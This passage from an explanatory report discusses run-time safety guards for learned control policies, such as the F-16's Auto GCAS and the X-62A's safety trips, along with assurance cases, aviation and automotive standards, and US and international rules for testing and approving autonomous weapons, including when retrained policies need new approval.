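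The acceptable rates of missed hazards and false alarms depend on the consequences of each. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors with a fighter aircraft. A lift should almost never miss a person in the doorway, even if its doors sometimes reopen for no reason. In a fighter, an unnecessary manoeuvre interrupts the mission and may lead the pilot to turn the system off.

### The F-16's automatic ground-collision system

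The US Air Force has used a guard of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014, though it protects human pilots instead of supervising a learned policy. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft level and pulls up at 5 g.

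In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground, while his instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are probably old, since Lockheed Martin's appears beside plans for 2019 and 2020. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground has caused about 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, and AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these. The saves show that the system works in real emergencies, but calculating its success rate would also require counting the emergencies in which it failed.

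The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At the student's average rate of descent, an aircraft would drop at least 1,350 feet in that time.

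Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it needs has failed. According to AFRL, it relies on GPS and its terrain database. Like the braking guard, it can therefore act too late if its position estimate is wrong, and it can't avoid a hill that is missing from the database.

### Learned policies on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat aircraft that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to evaluate experimental flight controls. In 2022, the school upgraded the aircraft's computers to run learned policies but kept the existing guard, a system of "safety trips" that dates from the 1990s. The Air Current reports that this system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The safety pilots can also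 disengage the policy.

The first flights under learned control took place in December 2022. AFRL describes 12 flights against simulated opponents, with its own policies flying the long-range fights and those of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme flying the close-range ones. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) says that ACE went from simulated F-16s to a real one in less than three years. ACE's 21 test flights continued until September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

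Engineers could replace one policy with another in minutes. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that they retrained the AI daily, updated the flight control software overnight and flew it the next morning. Over the programme, they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. This pace was possible because the safety trips stayed the same and did not depend on how the policy worked. Engineers would find it very hard to match if they had to collect new evidence for every version.

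The team approached close combat gradually. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, first in defensive manoeuvres, then in offensive ones and finally nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. Automatic safety trips may still have occurred, but Kohler gives no count of them. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying. His rating covers the policy together with the safety trips and the pilots, so it doesn't show how safe the policy would be alone.

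The flights showed that a learned policy can control a full-size fighter, and they gave engineers data on how real flight differs from simulation. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the ACE team got a liquid time-constant network, a type of neural network, flying within six months. It also lists what the tests lacked, including real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents.

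The Air Force has since begun to test policies with real sensors. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes two test programmes in April 2026. In the first, HAVE HEAT, a policy used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. Even if no attempt failed and the attempts were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 10.5 percent.

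The second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, installed another company's policy and tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The next stage of the upgrade will add a radar, more computing capacity and modern data links.

### What a guard costs and what it leaves out

Each safety margin makes a guard act earlier. The braking guard acts at 50 metres if everything is as expected. Allowing for a 10-metre sensor error raises this to 60, and also allowing for a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared raises it to 70. With these margins, a guard that treated the car ahead as stationary would brake almost constantly on a busy motorway. It could instead account for the other car's speed, but its guarantee would then depend on an assumption about how hard that car can brake.

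People may disable a guard if it intervenes too often, or if they expect it to. Before the Tempe accident, Uber had disabled emergency braking in its test car while the car was under computer control, to reduce the risk of erratic behaviour.

A guard can also keep a vehicle safe without letting it finish its task. Suppose a robot's charger is behind a wall and its policy keeps commanding it to drive straight ahead. The guard stops the robot in front of the wall, so it never crashes but also never reaches the charger. To guarantee that the robot arrives, engineers would also need a backup that can find a way around the wall, and a proof that this backup reaches the charger.

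The guard prevents only the harms its designers listed. Auto GCAS protects against hitting the ground, so Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system to prevent collisions between aircraft.

Hobbs and colleagues stress that run-time assurance does not replace confidence in the policy. If the guard's failures are independent of the situations that require it,

accident rate = rate at which the policy needs the guard × chance that the guard fails

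Suppose that the guard fails once in 100,000 interventions and that the target is at most one accident in a billion hours. To meet the target, the policy can need the guard no more than once in 10,000 hours on average. If it needs the guard every hour, the accident rate is 10,000 times the target. It is also doubtful that the policy and the guard fail independently when they use the same camera, because fog could make both fail at once.

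### Weapons without a safe fallback

A backup controller needs a safe state to bring the vehicle to. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that backup controllers typically perform simple stopping procedures or other safe operations. A car can usually stop, and a small drone can land. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle, but only until its fuel runs low. The X-62A's safety trips can hand control to a human pilot, but an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to take over.

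Some weapons have no safe fallback once they are in flight. Before launch, the obvious fallback is not to fire. After launch, a missile cannot wait while somebody investigates a doubtful target. If it continues, it may hit the wrong object. If it turns away or destroys itself, it or its debris still lands somewhere, and aborting an interceptor may also let an incoming missile through. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado faced a similar choice before firing, because holding fire could have been fatal if the aircraft had been a missile.

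Even where aborting is the less harmful choice, the guard needs a trusted sign that the target is wrong. Suppose a weapon's sensors select the wrong object in 30 of 1,000 cases, and an independent check detects 90 percent of these errors but also rejects 5 percent of correct targets. The check stops 27 of the 30 wrong attacks, but also about 49 of the 970 correct ones. If the check uses the same sensor data, it may repeat the original mistake. If its detection rate fell to 20 percent as a result, it would stop only 6 of the 30 wrong attacks.

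A human operator can provide the sign instead, but only if the operator has better information than the weapon, enough time to act and a working radio link. The designers must also decide what the weapon does if the link fails. If the weapon aborts, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio, and if it continues, the operator can't stop a mistaken attack while the radio is jammed.

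## What evidence do regulators and armed forces require?

None of the methods described so far covers a whole vehicle or weapon. A proof about steering assumes that the camera reports the right position, a test record applies to one version of the software in certain conditions, and a guard needs a safe state to fall back on. The people who approve a system have to weigh all of this together. They increasingly ask for an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its operational domain.

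### A small assurance case

Suppose a developer claims that a camera-based lane keeper, used on dry motorways in daylight, leaves its lane on at most one drive in 1,000. The argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays in its lane if the camera's position error is below 20 centimetres | Closed-loop proof | The modelled tyres and steering match the real ones |
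| The error reaches 20 centimetres on at most one drive in 1,000 | 3,000 independent test drives without such an error | Customers will drive in similar conditions |
| The car runs the policy that engineers proved and tested | Matching hashes and a valid signature | Nobody has stolen the signing key |
| The system hands over to the driver in rain or darkness | Tests of the rain and light sensors | The driver takes over in time |

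The figure in the second row comes from the rule of three, at 95 percent confidence. That row limits the whole case, so a better proof in the first row would not help. To claim at most one departure in a million drives, the developer would need 3 million test drives without a departure, or a safeguard such as an independent monitor that catches most large errors.

The layout also shows which claims and evidence a doubt affects. If a reviewer notices that all 3,000 drives took place in June, the second claim no longer covers low winter sun, and neither does the main claim, but the proof and the signatures are unaffected.

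A safety case can look complete and still be wrong. Britain's Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who compiled the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed the hazard that caused the fire.

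### AMLAS and UL 4600

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that the University of York published in 2021, explains how to build the part of the safety case that covers a learned component. Developers begin with the hazards of the whole vehicle and work out what the component must do to avoid them. In the example, this gives the 20-centimetre limit. They then require the data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and explain how they trained the model. They verify the model with data that the training team has not used, and check that it still works once installed. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

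UL 4600, an American standard first issued in 2020, covers whole vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists the topics a safety case must address, and an independent assessor checks whether the case addresses them. Developers must also choose indicators that show, after release, whether the safety case's assumptions still hold. For the lane keeper, one indicator might be how often the positions from the camera and the map differ by more than 20 centimetres.

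Both documents help a reviewer find gaps in an argument, but neither sets a tolerable accident rate, so someone else has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Civil aviation

EASA calls its approach learning assurance. Its 2024 guidance asks developers to describe the network's operational domain in measurable terms, derive data requirements from that domain and show that the data cover it. It also asks them to keep training and test data separate and estimate how much worse the network might perform on unseen data. They should verify the network after training and again after converting it for the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its outputs.

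In November 2025, EASA proposed turning much of this into formal specifications in NPA 2025-07, a notice that opens a consultation and does not approve any product. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still drafting ARP6983/ED-324 in 2025. This process standard is intended to do for learned components roughly what DO-178C does for hand-written software.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a work plan and contains no requirements for applicants to meet. It separates AI that stops learning before release from AI that keeps learning in service, and proposes starting with the first kind in low-risk uses.

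These documents leave out some kinds of learned control policy. The 2024 EASA guidance covers networks whose parameters are frozen before approval, but does not yet cover reinforcement learning. The draft SAE standard concentrates on supervised learning, in which each training example has a correct answer. A network that reproduces the ACAS Xu table would fit this description, and one that imitates an expert might too. A policy trained to fly by trial and error in a simulator would not, even if its parameters were frozen.

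### Road vehicles

The main car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with harm that occurs when everything works as designed. The Tempe accident was of this kind, because Uber's software made no provision for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Under ISO 21448, developers sort scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and safe or hazardous. They redesign the system to handle the known hazards, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptably low. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so a safety argument based on it does not address poisoned data.

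ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components in cars. Developers who follow it write safety requirements for the component and its datasets, analyse how gaps in the data could cause harm, and collect the results in an assurance argument. They keep checking that argument while the cars are in use.

These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, whereas UN vehicle regulations bind the countries that apply them. UN Regulation 157 allows automated lane keeping at up to 130 kilometres an hour, but only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The approving authority examines how the manufacturer manages safety and tests the car. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft of wider rules for automated driving, which would also require a safety case and reporting on cars in service.

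Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must assess whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and go back to the authority if it does. The United States does not require comparable approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government acts mainly through recalls such as Waymo's.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), contains the main American rules for autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may steer itself to them. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

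The directive requires both kinds of weapon to undergo "rigorous" verification and realistic testing. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or get input from an operator. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and check resistance to cyberattack. The directive lists decoys, false signals and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure, so it also covers tampering with training data.

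Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before they enter service. At the first review, the officials check the design and the test plans. At the second, they check that testing accounted for enemy action, that operators can understand the weapon and switch it off, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings and data. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

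The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, so a neural network could fly a missile all the way to its target without that review, provided that an operator chose the target. It also exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships against objects such as incoming missiles. The testing requirements still apply to all of these weapons.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It has an under secretary oversee the setting of minimum thresholds, and explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a weapon that defends a ship against missiles carries very different risks from one that searches a town for vehicles. But the word "sufficient" leaves much to the reviewers' judgment. Thirty firings without a failure are compatible with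 a failure rate of almost 10 percent, and the directive does not specify whether that would be enough.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy, which dates from 2012, had never had a fixed revision cycle. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still arguing over what the new definitions should be. No revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can read.

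A revision may exist without being public. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The revised doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that AI is reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. Test records and proofs cover stated conditions, so they offer little support for claims about performance outside them.

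The memorandum also requires safeguards against a supplier materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. These would help stop an unannounced update from invalidating earlier tests. The memorandum set another deadline, in early October, for officials to submit standard methods of testing and verification. These methods will be published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may not be able to judge them.

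### Record keeping and monitoring in practice

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). This record becomes part of a package of evidence similar to a software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

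This rule is mainly about AI that writes code. An investigator could not use a list of a coding assistant's datasets to find out which recordings trained a weapon's network, or who had altered them. Directive 3000.09 is closer to what an investigator needs, since it calls for data sources that the relevant staff can audit. The September instruction does direct departments to set performance benchmarks for each AI system and to keep monitoring its performance in operation.

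The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in how the Pentagon follows its own principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, describes the review, which GAO published on 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed ten officials, each responsible for a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The officials' work included identifying targets and processing surveillance data.

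Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. A careful team should find risks, and one that reports none may not have looked. It is more worrying that four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. An assurance case that relies on monitoring to detect changed conditions is incomplete if nobody has arranged that monitoring.

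Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. KJZZ also reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The Pentagon agreed to address the understaffing and clarify who is responsible for oversight, but had done neither by 22 October.

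### Legal review and the British rules

New weapons also need a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires similar reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before a weapon enters service. It also requires a legal review of modifications.

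Whether a weapon that picks its own targets is lawful depends partly on test results. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. Suppose a recogniser mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one in 1 percent of cases in clear weather and 15 percent in fog. A lawyer might accept its use in clear weather, away from civilian traffic, and reject it in fog. The lawyer can separate the two cases only if the testers report them separately, since an average would hide the problem. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons, does not say how much testing is enough, and states do not have to publish their reviews.

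Britain, which is bound by Article 36, added rules for military AI in November 2024. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, covers a system from planning and data collection through use and disposal. Teams must assess ethical and safety risks, test the system, keep records and monitor it in service. Named senior officials are responsible for compliance. Like the American directive, JSP 936 mostly describes who must produce evidence and who must judge it, and leaves the required failure rate to each project.

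### The UN weapons conference

International negotiations have not yet produced a common standard. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, its member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

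Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. A ban on unpredictable weapons would require states to agree on what evidence shows that a learned policy is predictable. A low failure rate in tests might not be enough, since an enemy could seek out the situations in which the policy fails.

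The Pentagon wants its planned Autonomous Warfare Command to start operating by 1 October 2027, more than a year before the experts' mandate ends, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The dispute over speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that slow approval is dangerous. On 28 September 2026, he signed a memo on defences against drones, which have increasingly flown over American bases without permission. ExecutiveGov reports that, under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials must explain any refusal in writing, and should generally complete legal reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, they can give interim approval while the remaining paperwork continues. In a corrected version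 from November, he told officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Many of these defences do not use learned policies. Those that do may still be exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09's exemption for supervised weapons that defend bases. The safety and legal reviews that the memo speeds up would then be among the main remaining checks.

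Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth about the planned revision of the directive that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians, and that a single incident might end US access to a foreign base. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets one day, but he said that people must first be confident it will direct violence only where they intend (Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

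A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a base faces a 1 percent chance each month of a damaging attack that a new system would stop. A three-month review then costs a 3 percent chance of damage. Suppose also that the system has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious fault, that such a fault would bring down a friendly aircraft in 40 percent of cases, and that the review would find half of these faults. The review prevents

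0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 2 percent

If both outcomes are equally bad, the delay does more harm than the review prevents. A review that found 90 percent of the faults would prevent 3.6 percent and justify the delay. For an airliner, even the weaker review would do so. Nobody has reliable values for most of these numbers, but the example suggests that better testing methods would weaken the argument for skipping reviews.

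Interim approval depends on what counts as low risk, which the department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, does not quantify. A few dozen trials could reveal a high failure rate but would be too few to show that the rate was low.

### When retraining needs a new approval

The same memo limits repeat safety checks, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Once one of the armed services has reviewed a system in a given configuration and for a given use, no service may repeat the review unless a "material change" introduces a new risk. This is sensible when one service wants to buy a jammer that another has already checked. With a learned policy, it is unclear whether new parameters count as a new configuration. They can change the system's behaviour even if the aircraft,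 the network's structure and the code stay the same.

Directive 3000.09 is similarly open to interpretation. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can reprogram the algorithms with new data quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Developers are thus expected to retrain often, but the directive does not specify how much retraining would trigger a review.

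People who want to treat retraining as routine can point out that an enemy may change its drones within weeks, and that a long review keeps the old policy in service, possibly with a known fault. And if the safety argument rests on an unchanged guard, as it did on the X-62A, replacing the policy behind it affects that argument very little.

Retraining can change behaviour that nobody thinks to recheck, and the new data may contain poisoned examples. The memo's wording is somewhat circular for a neural network, because engineers may have to test the new version to learn whether it creates a new risk. Small changes can also add up. The directive partly guards against this by having a modified weapon compared with the version officials approved, rather than with the previous version.

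Directive 3000.09 requires some testing after any change to a weapon that has passed its initial operational tests. Testers must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. They also look for new "operating states", and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require tests of the whole system. Checking for new states suits software with distinct modes, such as searching, tracking and attacking. But a weapon with a retrained recogniser could keep the same modes and start to mistake a bus for a military vehicle, which this check would not reveal.

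Comparing the old and new versions on recorded data is a cheap first step. Suppose that both make the same choice, to brake or not to brake, on a million independent observations from the old version's drives. By the rule of three, they disagree on at most three decisions in a million. A ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second has 6,000 decisions, so the chance of at least one disagreement per drive is at most

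6,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 1.8 percent

Both versions would drive identically until their first disagreement, so the old test record still applies to at least 98.2 percent of drives. The remaining 1.8 percent is small enough that the record could help support a claim of one failure in 20 drives, but too large for a claim of one in a million. Real observations are also correlated, which weakens the bound.

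Proofs are easier to renew. The 2026 verifier competition allowed 116 seconds for each of its 186 ACAS Xu problems, so a developer with the same tools could recheck a retrained set of similar networks in about six hours. The approving authority could require such a proof for every update without first deciding whether the change was material.

It therefore seems reasonable to treat a retrained policy according to what its assurance case relies on. If the case relies on an unchanged guard and on proofs that engineers have rerun, retraining can be fairly routine. If it relies on tests of the policy's own decisions, as it usually would for a weapon's target recogniser, the retrained policy needs new tests and probably a new approval.
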